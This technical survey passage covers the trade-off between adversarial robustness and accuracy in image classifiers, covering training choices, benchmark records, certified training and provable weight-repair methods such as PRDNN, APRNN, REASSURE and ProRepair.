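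*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) identifies another source of the loss, which arises even when a perfect classifier exists and every altered input has the correct label. Its example fits a weighted sum $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \theta_3 x_3$ to data. The true values include $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). This input determines only $\theta_3$, so fitting the data with the smallest possible weights sets the other two to zero, which is correct for $\theta_2$ but leaves an error of 1 in $\theta_1$.

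Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output of 1 changes the solution to $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 0.5$. This halves the error in $\theta_1$ but makes $\theta_2$ wrong by 0.5. If test inputs vary more than three times as much along $x_2$ as along $x_1$, the average squared error on ordinary inputs goes up. With enough varied examples, the data would determine every weight and this harm would disappear.

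On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as the labeled training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it as they added more. Both findings could be right if the loss in accuracy first grows and then shrinks as data is added, as it does in a theoretical analysis that Raghunathan and colleagues discuss.

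*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) describes tasks where a perfect robust classifier exists but no training method can learn it from a realistic number of examples. Each input has many features that are −1 or +1, and an arbitrary hidden rule determines the label from them. One more feature also reveals the label, but it is so small that an attacker can erase it. An ordinary classifier uses this small feature, but a robust one has to learn the hidden rule. Because the rule has no pattern, the robust classifier can only memorize combinations. With 22 of the ±1 features, there are over 4 million combinations, and a training set of 50,000 covers at most 1.2% of them, so a robust classifier is right barely more than half the time.

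Like this task, CIFAR-10 contains faint signals that are useful to an ordinary classifier but easy for an attacker to override. When Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, only about 2% of the variation remained, yet an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy. Retraining on the standard 50,000 images is therefore likely to reduce accuracy, even if a perfect classifier exists. More data is the most promising way to limit the loss.

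### The radius

The loss is generally smaller at small radii. Much of the evidence comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared nearly all of the 186 robust networks listed there with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The table combines his averages with results from Yang and colleagues for standard adversarial training. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

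| Data set | Radius | Clean accuracy lost | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet (Yang and colleagues) | 0.005, about 1.3/255 | 3.1 points | 82.3% | PGD, 10 steps |
| ImageNet, average of 30 networks (Bunzel) | 4/255 | 8.5 points | 46.7% | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-10 (Yang and colleagues) | 0.031, about 8/255 | 10.3 points | 43.5% | PGD, 10 steps |
| CIFAR-10, average of 98 networks (Bunzel) | 8/255 | 7.6 points | 53.4% | AutoAttack |

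Some data sets are harder than others, so the radius does not explain all of these differences. Comparing results on the same data set is cleaner. For CIFAR-10 networks that resist changes with a Euclidean length of 0.5, Bunzel found an average loss of only 3.5 points. Such changes are a weaker attack than one at 8/255, which can shift all 3,072 values at once and produce a change of length 1.7.

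A network's robust accuracy at 2/255 is always at least as high as at 8/255, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. An operator who only needs protection at 2/255 could therefore use a network trained at 8/255, but would probably lose clean accuracy to gain protection they don't need.

Training at a somewhat larger radius than the test radius also tends to lose much more clean accuracy than it gains in robustness. The appendix to *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* reports results for CIFAR-10 networks whose training attack radius grew from 8/255 to 10/255 partway through. In tests at 8/255, one training method gained 0.2 points of accuracy under AutoAttack but lost 4.5 points of clean accuracy, from 82.1% to 77.6%. Another gained 0.25 points under AutoAttack and lost 3.4 points of clean accuracy.

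Tests at several radii can also reveal a failed training run. True robust accuracy can never rise as the radius grows, because a larger ball contains every smaller one. Teymourian and colleagues plotted the FGSM accuracy of a network that had collapsed during single-step training at 8/255. The accuracy was very low at 2/255 and high again at 6/255. Someone who tested this network only with FGSM and only near the training radius would have thought it was robust.

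### The weight β

The weight on the TRADES penalty for changed predictions matters less than its prominence suggests, at least between 1 and 6. Yang and colleagues trained networks with three values and attacked them with ten steps of PGD. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack:

| Data set and radius | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 85.0% / 43.7% | 85.6% / 46.6% | 84.5% / 48.6% |
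| Restricted ImageNet, 0.005 | 92.3% / 79.9% | 90.8% / 82.3% | 88.9% / 82.1% |
| MNIST, 0.1, small network | 99.3% / 96.6% | 99.0% / 96.7% | 97.5% / 93.7% |
| MNIST, 0.1, larger network | 99.6% / 98.1% | 99.6% / 98.5% | 99.6% / 98.7% |

On CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 6 increased accuracy under attack by 4.9 points and reduced clean accuracy by half a point. This trade-off is much better than in Zhang and colleagues' original experiments, where the same change increased accuracy under attack by 7.5 points and reduced clean accuracy by 3.7. On Restricted ImageNet, both accuracies were lower with β at 6 than at 3.

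The MNIST rows show that the best weight depends on the network. The larger network kept improving up to β = 6, while the small one lost about 3 points of accuracy under attack between β = 3 and β = 6. The small network's clean training accuracy was also lower, at 97.5% instead of 99.2%. A small network apparently cannot satisfy a heavy penalty and still learn the task.

Most studies use a value of 5 or 6. For a new task, it is sensible to try 3 and 6 first and choose by testing on held-out images under a strong attack. Each additional value requires a full training run. The figures in the table come from a fairly weak attack, so differences of a point or less mean little.

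Robust accuracy alone is not enough to guide these choices when a system passes doubtful images to a person. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared many adversarial training methods and found several that raised robust accuracy but made the network's uncertainty a poorer guide to its errors. Such a network makes fewer mistakes under attack, but more of them can go unreviewed because it assigns them high confidence.

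### Overfitting and additional data

Longer adversarial training can make a network less robust. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, describe *robust overfitting*, in which robust accuracy on test images usually peaks partway through training and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. The standard remedy is to save the network regularly, attack each saved version on held-out images, and keep the most robust one.

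Lee and Chung trace the problem to particular training images. They trained ten CIFAR-10 networks of each type from different random starting points and took each network at its peak. With standard adversarial training, all ten ResNet-18 networks misclassified the same 8,360 of the 50,000 training images. They argue that if training continues, the network can fit such images only by memorizing meaningless details, which makes it easier to attack on other images. Their proof covers a simplified two-layer network.

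Common methods for reducing overfitting help in some cases. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Dropout raised the accuracy of TRADES with β = 6 on CIFAR-10 under PGD from 48.6% to 52.3% without reducing clean accuracy. On SVHN with β = 3, it raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. It did not improve accuracy under attack for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

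More images help more reliably, and they do not need human labels. *Robust self-training* trains an ordinary network on the labeled images, uses it to label a large set of unlabeled images, and then runs adversarial training on both sets. These labels are sometimes wrong, but they keep the robust network close to an accurate one on far more images. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in the weighted-sum setting with unlimited unlabeled data, the method never increases the error on ordinary inputs, and that attacks do not raise the resulting model's error.

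Real networks do not achieve this, but they come closer. Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 unlabeled images with a WideResNet-28-10, a network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width. The attack was PGD with 20 steps at 8/255:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unlabeled images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
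| Standard adversarial training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Standard adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The additional images reduced the clean accuracy lost to TRADES from 11.2 points to 6.7, based on a fair comparison with an ordinary network that also had them. The labels from the ordinary network were essential. A method that used the unlabeled images only to penalize changed predictions reached 56.5% accuracy under attack and just 83.2% on clean images.

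These conditions were favorable, because the unlabeled images came from Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 itself comes from. An operator with a specialized task may have no such collection, and may have to generate images instead. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on as many as 300 million artificial CIFAR-10 images from diffusion models. To find out how far this approach could go, they trained networks of many sizes on data sets of different sizes and qualities and fitted a formula to the loss:

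$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{u}} + \frac{B}{D^{v}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights in the network and $D$ is the number of training images. The exponents $u$ and $v$ determine how quickly the loss falls as $N$ and $D$ grow. $E$ is the loss that remains however large $N$ and $D$ become, and both $E$ and $B$ depend on the quality of the images.

Image quality also affects how best to divide additional computation between the network and the data. Bartoldson and colleagues found that, with poor images, ten times as much computation is best used by making the network about 5.4 times larger and the data set only 1.9 times larger. With good images, the best factors were about 3.6 for the network and 2.7 for the data set. Earlier record holders had not used the best proportions, and by correcting this, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous best robust accuracy with 20% less training computation.

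The formula also predicts a limit of about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even with unlimited perfect images. This agrees with the estimate that one in ten attacked images no longer fits its label. Reaching that limit with current methods would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

### The network

Larger networks do better under adversarial training. In Lee and Chung's experiments, the number of training images that all ten networks misclassified fell from 13,898 for MobileNet-V2, a compact network for phones, to 2,608 for a WideResNet-34-10. With TRADES, it fell from 12,261 to 4,511. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares networks trained with TRADES on Tiny ImageNet test images. A ResNet-18 had 46.8% clean accuracy and 16.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a WideResNet-28-10 had 51.1% and 20.0%.

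If the deployed network has to be small, adversarial distillation can train it (the student) to imitate a large robust network (the teacher). The results are unpredictable. Lee and Chung found that a more robust teacher sometimes produced a less robust student. They attribute this to the teacher's confident predictions on images that the student is too small to learn, which push the student toward memorizing. They recommend a teacher whose predictions on those images are uncertain.

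The design of the network matters as well as its size. Convolutional networks such as ResNet move small filters across a picture. Vision transformers divide it into square patches and use *attention*, which lets each patch draw on information from any other. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, compared ImageNet networks of roughly similar size, all adversarially trained at 4/255. The last column gives accuracy under a different attack, which limits the Euclidean length of the change to 2 and can therefore alter individual pixels by more than 4/255.

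| Network | Type | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Euclidean attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolution | 68.9% | 36.7% | 19.2% |
| DeiT-S | attention | 66.4% | 35.6% | 40.1% |
| XCiT-S | attention and convolution | 72.8% | 41.7% | 45.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | modernized convolution | 70.7% | 46.2% | 30.6% |

Attention gave no advantage against the attack used in training. DeiT-S was slightly worse than ResNet-50, and the most robust network, ConvNeXt-T, has no attention. However, both networks with attention did better against the Euclidean attack than both networks without it. This advantage may matter more than a few points at the training radius if an operator cannot be sure what kind of change an attacker will make.

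ConvNeXt is a ResNet with a series of changes borrowed from transformers. Croce and Hein tested the changes separately in short, 16-epoch training runs. One change was a *patch stem*, a first layer that cuts the picture into non-overlapping squares. Another replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth version of it.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 28.1% |
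| with GELU | 61.8% | 29.6% |
| with patch stem | 61.4% | 27.4% |
| with patch stem and GELU | 64.4% | 33.4% |
| with patch stem, GELU and wider depth-wise convolutions | 64.6% | 35.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 65.2% | 37.9% |

The patch stem and GELU each made almost no difference alone, but together they added 5.3 points of robust accuracy. Depth-wise convolutions, which filter each channel of the picture separately, added a little more. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images and has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so only the larger differences are reliable.

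The evidence on normalization is less clear. Normalization layers rescale the values inside a network to keep training stable. Batch normalization rescales them using averages over many pictures, while layer normalization uses only the values of the current picture. When Croce and Hein replaced batch normalization with layer normalization in a partly converted ResNet, robust accuracy rose from 31.5% to 34.0% and clean accuracy fell from 64.6% to 62.6%. Both changes are close to the sampling error, so this experiment is not a good reason to choose a network for its normalization.

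### The strongest networks on RobustBench

RobustBench is the usual source for current records. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks and aims to list the lowest robust accuracy demonstrated for each network. Its records have not changed recently, and the newest networks in Bunzel's 2026 survey date from 2024.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bunzel lists a WideResNet-94-16 with the MeanSparse method as the most robust network. It has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first, which has the same architecture and a robust accuracy of about 74%.

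Bartoldson and colleagues trained that network with the TRADES loss at β = 5. The original 2019 TRADES network used almost the same loss, with β = 6, and reached 53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so most of the improvement since then has come from more data, larger networks and more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million artificial images, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. That would take about a month on a single high-end GPU at its full theoretical speed, and longer in practice.

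On ImageNet at 4/255, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* gives first place to a Swin-L, a large transformer that restricts attention to local windows. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give figures for a Swin-L from another group and for three other robust networks, based on 1,000 images:

| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
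|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The best convolutional network and the best transformer are nearly the same size, and their scores are too close to rank them reliably using 1,000 images. ResNet-101 had a shorter and simpler training schedule than the other three networks, which trained for 300 epochs, so its design does not fully explain its low score. To limit computation, the training attack used three PGD steps instead of the usual ten. Even so, 300 epochs on 1.28 million images took about 1.5 billion gradient computations, because each image needed three for the attack and one for the weight update in every epoch.

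A network can rank high on RobustBench and still classify some pictures differently from people. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of these four networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time. On the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network, each network predicted an individual's choice about half the time, no better than chance. Adversarial training does not cover these pictures, because they are not small alterations of photographs.

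### Certified training

None of these networks comes with a proof. *Certified training* is the form of retraining that makes proofs possible. It replaces the attack inside the training loop with a verifier:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\overline{L}(\theta, B(x,\epsilon), y)\big], \qquad \overline{L}(\theta, B(x,\epsilon), y) \ge \max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} L(\theta, x', y).$$

Training lowers $\overline{L}$, the verifier's upper bound on the worst loss in the ball, so the network also becomes easier to verify. After training, the verifier checks each test picture. The share it proves both correct and locally robust is the *certified accuracy*, which is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

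Researchers often use a radius of 2/255 for certified training on CIFAR-10, because the bounds are much tighter at a small radius. In the earlier example, a ReLU's input ranged from −1 to 3, and the verifier's error was up to 0.75. If that range belongs to a radius of 8/255, it shrinks to roughly 0.5 to 1.5 at 2/255. The input is then always positive, so the ReLU passes it through unchanged and adds no error. At 8/255, far more units have input ranges that cross zero, and training can make the bounds tight only by restricting the network severely.

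Another approach builds the robustness guarantee into the network. In a *1-Lipschitz* network, the list of scores never changes by more than the input does, with both changes measured as Euclidean lengths. The gap between two scores can then change by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the input change. If the correct label leads every other label by more than $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$, no input change of length $\epsilon$ can change the prediction. This can be checked without a verifier, using one subtraction per label.

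Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 for changes of Euclidean length 36/255. The same architecture reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one loss function and 61.7% certified accuracy with another, but no setting achieved both. Other 1-Lipschitz networks could fit the training images with almost perfect guarantees but did much worse on test images, so the limit was again the amount of data. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy, while more computation on the same data helped much less.

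A guarantee for changes of length up to 36/255 does not cover all changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value. Shifting all 3,072 values by 2/255 is a change of length 111/255, about three times what the guarantee allows. If every value can change, the guarantee covers shifts of only about 0.65/255 each, less than one brightness level. An operator who needs proofs against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value should therefore both train with a verifier's bounds and report certified accuracy at that radius.

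## Patching by solving for new weights

Certified training produces proofs by retraining the whole network. An operator who only needs to correct a list of known failures can often compute new weights directly, with a guarantee that those failures are fixed. This is possible because even a complicated ReLU network behaves very simply around any single input.

### From a repair to a linear program

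For a given input, every ReLU is either on or off, depending on whether it receives a positive value. The complete list of these states is the input's *activation pattern*. While the pattern stays the same, each ReLU just multiplies by 1 or 0, and the network is a chain of weighted sums. A change to the weights of one layer then changes the scores in exact proportion. If $\Delta$ lists the changes to that layer's weights, the new scores are

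$$N(x;\Delta) = N(x) + J_x\,\Delta,$$

where $J_x$ holds the rate at which each score responds to each weight. If two layers changed at once, the formula would multiply unknown weights by one another and would no longer be linear.

The requirement that the network label $x$ correctly is linear too, since it only says that the correct score must exceed every other score by some small margin $m$. The repair therefore becomes

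$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad N(x;\Delta)_y - N(x;\Delta)_i \ge m$$

for every $x$ in the repair set, with correct label $y$, and every wrong label $i$. This is a *linear program*, a type of problem for which fast commercial solvers exist. The size $\|\Delta\|$ can be either the largest single change or the sum of all the changes. The solver returns the smallest $\Delta$ that meets every constraint, or proves that there is none.

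### A repair with two weights

Suppose a network's last layer computes a single score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ from two features, and a positive score means "panda" while a negative one means "gibbon". The weights are (1, −1). An altered panda photograph has the features (1, 2), so its score is 1 − 2 = −1, which is wrong. The repair must raise it to at least 0.1, so the changes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ have to satisfy

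$$\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 \ge 1.1.$$

Minimizing the largest weight change means changing both weights by the same amount, 1.1/3 ≈ 0.367. The new weights are about (1.367, −0.633), and the panda's score is 0.1.

A gibbon photograph with the features (2, 2.5) originally scored −0.5, which was correct. With the new weights it scores about 1.15, so the network now labels the gibbon "panda". This is drawdown, and it happened even though the solver made the smallest possible change to the weights. A small change in the weights can still change a score a lot if the features are large. The gibbon's features are larger than the panda's, so the repair moved the gibbon's score by 1.65 and the panda's by only 1.1.

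One remedy is to add the gibbon to the program and require its score to be at most −0.1. The best weights are then (−0.3, 0.2), which give the panda 0.1 and the gibbon −0.1. But the largest change to a weight is now 1.3, more than three times what it was before, and both weights have switched sign, which puts the classification of any picture not in the program at risk. Some requirements can't be met at all. For example, a gibbon with the features (2, 4) always has twice the panda's score, so no weights can give the panda a positive score and the gibbon a negative one.

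### Freezing the activation pattern

The example changed the last layer, which has no ReLU after it. Changing weights in an earlier layer can switch later units on or off, and the linear formula then no longer holds. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that finding a single-layer repair is NP-hard in general. A previous method that tried to solve the problem directly could repair only three points in a small aircraft network after running for days.

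Their own method, PRDNN, avoids the difficulty by making two copies of the network. The activation copy keeps the original weights and determines which units are on. The value copy computes the scores, and the solver changes one of its layers. The activation copy never changes, so the patterns stay fixed and the linear formula is exact. PRDNN either finds the smallest change to the chosen layer or proves that no change to that layer of the value copy is enough. Point repair also works for smooth units such as tanh, because the value copy can replace the curve with its tangent.

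The same construction can repair some regions of the input space. Activation patterns divide this space into *linear regions*, and the repaired network is linear inside each one. If its scores are correct at the corners of a linear region, they are correct throughout it. A line from a clean digit to its foggy version crosses many linear regions, and PRDNN needs constraints only at the ends of the line and at each point where it passes from one region to the next. At each of these crossings, PRDNN applies two sets of constraints, one for each side, because the repaired network's scores can jump there. For 100 lines, this came to 16,024 points.

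Sotoudeh and Thakur compared PRDNN with fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the repair set alone. On these fog lines the results were mixed:

| Repair of 100 fog lines | Drawdown | Accuracy gained on unseen foggy digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN, second layer | 2.4 points | 42.9 points | 11 minutes |
| PRDNN, third layer | 5.9 points | 46.0 points | 18 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, smaller steps | 3.2 points | 60.0 points | 2 seconds |
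| Fine-tuning, larger steps | 31.4 points | 37.7 points | 3 seconds |

When well tuned, fine-tuning improved results on unseen digits more than PRDNN did and reduced clean accuracy by a similar amount. But it gives no guarantee for the points between its samples on each line, and it did much worse with a poorly chosen step size, whereas PRDNN doesn't use one.

PRDNN's results were better on SqueezeNet, which Sotoudeh and Thakur cut down to nine ImageNet classes. The repair set was 752 unaltered photographs that modern networks often misclassify. PRDNN corrected all of them in eight and a half minutes with a drawdown of 5.3 points, while fine-tuning took between one and three hours and had a drawdown of at least 13.4 points. PRDNN's figures are for the best of ten layers. Trying all ten in sequence takes over four hours, and two of them had no solution. Sotoudeh and Thakur also chose the best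 layer by its drawdown on the same set of about 500 pictures they used to measure the 5.3 points, so the drawdown on new pictures may be somewhat larger.

### Adding a patch for one linear region

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, object that changing even one weight can affect the output everywhere, as it did in the gibbon example. Their method, REASSURE, keeps all the original weights unchanged. For each failure, it finds the linear region that contains the input and builds a patch module, a small network whose output is added to the original network's output.

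The module has two parts. One is a linear correction $p(x)$ that makes the output correct throughout the region while keeping the largest correction as small as possible. The other is a support network $g(x)$, which equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 a short distance outside it. The module combines them as

$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(p(x) + K g(x) - K\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-p(x) + K g(x) - K\big),$$

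where $K$ is at least as large as any correction. Suppose $K = 5$ and the correction at some point is −0.9. Inside the region, $g = 1$ and the module outputs −0.9. Just outside, where $g$ has fallen to 0.9, it outputs −0.4, and where $g = 0$ it outputs nothing.

To find $p$, the solver must control its largest value over the whole region. Fu and Li use linear programming duality, a standard result, to turn that maximum into a few more linear constraints. This lets REASSURE handle inputs of 784 pixels, because it never has to list the region's corners. But each region it repairs is a linear region defined by the network's weights. A ball of radius 0.1 around a digit can cross a huge number of these regions, so patching one does not make the network locally robust at that radius.

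REASSURE reduces accuracy very little. When Fu and Li used it to repair 87 faulty regions of a small collision-avoidance network, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%, compared with 85.6% after PRDNN. On MNIST, accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0% after they repaired 100 misclassified digits, but the whole gain comes from those digits, which were part of the 10,000-digit test set. For a ten-class version of the larger network AlexNet, Fu and Li attached the patches close to the output, which gives up the guarantee that distant inputs stay unaffected. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3% after 50 repairs, compared with 68.9% after PRDNN.

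REASSURE also helps very little beyond the listed failures, and Ma and colleagues call it essentially a lookup table. Fu and Li state theorems that it always finds a repair and that the repair is always correct, but Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, write that later work has shown REASSURE to be neither complete nor sound.

### Keeping the architecture

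PRDNN doubles the number of weights, and REASSURE adds a module for every region. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) introduces APRNN, which changes the weights of the original network and adds nothing to it. APRNN keeps the linear formula valid by adding the activation pattern to the linear program as constraints. For each repair input, the solver must choose weights that keep each unit on if it was on and off if it was off.

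In one example, a network with one input and three hidden units outputs 0.25 for the input −1.5 and −0.25 for −0.5. Both outputs should lie between −0.1 and 0.1. For both inputs, one hidden unit is on and the other two are off. Constraints keep those states fixed while the solver changes the active unit's weight from −1 to −0.4 and the final bias, a constant added to the weighted sum, from −0.5 to −0.2. The outputs become 0.1 and −0.1.

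APRNN can change the weights of one layer together with the biases of that layer and every later one, because biases are added and so never create products of unknowns. Tao and colleagues say that this extra freedom improves repairs in practice. However, the restriction on patterns rules out every repair that switches a unit, so the solver may find no solution even when a repair exists.

Tao and colleagues report that APRNN is faster than PRDNN and REASSURE, generalizes better, and can handle large ImageNet networks such as ResNet152. Ma and colleagues later tested APRNN on networks with a planted trigger that causes a wrong label, using 50 pictures containing the trigger as the repair set. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, APRNN lost less than one percentage point of clean accuracy. On a VGG network for traffic signs with a different kind of trigger, it met all 50 constraints, but its guarantee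 covered only the repair set, and clean accuracy fell from 97.6% to 5.4%. PRDNN reduced the same network's clean accuracy to 8.4%.

### Why listing corners fails for images

To repair a ball, APRNN forces the network to have the same activation pattern at every corner, which makes it linear throughout the ball, and then constrains the scores at every corner. The ball is a box, and a box in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners. If an attacker can alter 16 pixels, there are 65,536 corners. According to Ma and colleagues, the resulting linear program has over a billion coefficients and takes more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory to solve. The ball around an MNIST digit has $2^{784}$ corners, or about $10^{236}$, and the one around a CIFAR-10 picture has $2^{3072}$, so faster computers will not make this method feasible.

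Even when the corners fit in memory, requiring one pattern for all of them leaves the solver few possible solutions. Ma and colleagues ran 20 repairs at each of several sizes, with one ball per repair. On CIFAR-10, APRNN succeeded in all 20 when the attacker could alter up to 7 values, in 15 with 8 or 9 values, and in none with 10. With 20 balls to repair at once, it failed every time at 6 values. On MNIST, it mostly succeeded with 16 pixels, but in the worst case accuracy fell by 20 points.

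PRDNN has a related problem because it needs the corners of every linear region inside the ball, and its method for computing those regions handles only one or two dimensions in networks of realistic size. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore repaired lines between clean and foggy images and two-dimensional slices, but never a full ball around an image.

### Bounds in place of corners

A verifier's bounds cover a whole ball without a list of its corners, but the usual formulas require known weights. The sloping upper line for a ReLU depends on the range of the unit's input, which depends on the weights the solver has to find.

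PREPARED, the method of Tao and Thakur, writes the bounds as linear constraints on the unknown weights. Suppose an input value $x$ lies between −1 and 3 and the network multiplies it by an unknown weight $w$. The largest possible product is either $-w$ or $3w$, depending on the sign of $w$. An upper bound $v$ is therefore valid whenever

$$v \ge -w \quad\text{and}\quad v \ge 3w.$$

If $w = 2$, this requires $v \ge 6$, and if $w = -2$, it requires $v \ge 2$. Both constraints are linear, so the solver can choose $w$ and $v$ together. For a ReLU, the upper bound on the output must be at least zero and at least the upper bound on the input, and these two conditions are exact. The lower bound on the output is a fixed fraction of the lower bound on the input, which leaves some slack.

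A first layer connecting 784 pixels to 100 units needs about 314,000 constraints of this kind for its products, which makes a large but ordinary program. In later layers, both the incoming bounds and the weights would be unknown, so their products would not be linear. PREPARED therefore keeps the later weights fixed and changes only the biases there. For large networks, it can also limit the repair to the last few layers.

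Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on networks and properties from the 2022 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. PREPARED solved all 423 tasks that each had one violated property, while two alternatives, limited to ten minutes per task, solved 185 and 117. On 66 harder tasks that required all of a network's properties to hold, PREPARED solved 62 and the alternatives 45 and 48. Because no efficient method for the task existed, Tao and Thakur built the alternatives themselves by combining a verifier with either APRNN or a training method called DL2. The comparison shows that PREPARED solves problems that could not be solved efficiently before, but the size of its lead depends on how good those combinations were.

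### Repairing the early layers

ProRepair, the method of Ma and colleagues, divides the network into a feature extractor (the early layers) and a classifier (the later ones). PRDNN and APRNN usually change the later layers, which leaves the features of every picture in place but moves the boundaries between classes. This can cause many pictures to be misclassified at once. ProRepair leaves the classifier alone and changes the extractor, so that the features of the failing picture move to where the classifier already gives the right answer.

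The set of all features that the classifier labels "panda" is the *preimage* of that label. Computing it exactly is infeasible, but ProRepair needs only one small box inside it:

1. Compute the features of the altered panda and draw a small box around them, with a radius of 0.1 in most of the experiments.
2. Use a verifier to compute linear lower bounds, over that box, on the panda score minus each rival score. If all of them stay above zero, the whole box lies in the preimage and the search is over.
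3. Otherwise, move the center of the box to the corner where the failing bounds are highest, and return to step 2.
4. Train the extractor by gradient descent to bring the altered panda's features close to the center of the final box. Stop when every listed failure has the right label.

The earlier methods solve a linear program for the weights. ProRepair instead gets its guarantee by checking the result, and it reports failure if it runs out of attempts. In exchange, it can use many layers at once and is not limited to ReLU.

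To repair a region, ProRepair estimates the worst input from the verifier's bounds on the whole network, repairs that input as a point, and verifies the region again. If verification fails, it cuts the region in half and repeats the process on each half. It cuts along the input value that contributes most to the uncertainty, judged by the width of its range and its influence on the bounds. It returns a network only if the verifier has proved every part.

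ACAS Xu is a set of small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Ma and colleagues tested repair methods on 36 of these networks that violate the same safety property. ProRepair repaired all 36, each in 21 seconds or less, while APRNN repaired 8. If ProRepair had chosen where to cut by width alone, it would have repaired 34. The training and test data for ACAS Xu are not public, so nobody knows how the repairs affected the networks' other advice. Ma and colleagues did not test PREPARED, which had appeared the year before.

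They could measure side effects in a test on corrupted MNIST digits. They repaired 100 corrupted digits at a time, with 15 kinds of corruption such as fog and blur, and averaged the results for one small network:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on unseen corrupted digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 96.3% | 75.3% | – |
| PRDNN | 93.8% | 76.7% | 5 seconds |
| APRNN | 93.4% | 80.3% | 100 seconds |
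| REASSURE | 96.3% | 75.4% | 32 minutes |
| ProRepair | 95.6% | 88.1% | 2 seconds |

ProRepair gained the most on unseen digits and lost less than a point of clean accuracy, which supports leaving the classifier unchanged. REASSURE changed almost nothing beyond its repair set.

The repairs for balls around pictures covered either few values or a very small radius. On CIFAR-10, ProRepair succeeded in all 50 attempts when the attacker could alter 40 of a picture's 3,072 values, and in 41 of 50 when the attacker could alter 160. On MNIST, Ma and colleagues allowed changes to all 784 pixels, and ProRepair repaired 49 of 50 balls, but the radius was only 0.001. Brightness levels in an ordinary image file are about 0.004 apart, so such a small ball contains no other picture that the file could store. The usual MNIST radii of 0.05 to 0.3 are 50 to 300 times larger. Ma and colleagues say that the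 verifier is the limit because loose bounds lead to endless cutting without a proof, and that stronger verifiers let ProRepair handle more dimensions.

### Repairing language transformers

In transformers that classify text, the last layer is often tiny, with one row of weights per label, so a solver restricted to it has few weights to change. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs the layer before the last, which has 768 × 768 weights in BERT and DistilBERT. The attacks in the paper replace words or alter spelling, so they have no radius in the sense used for images.

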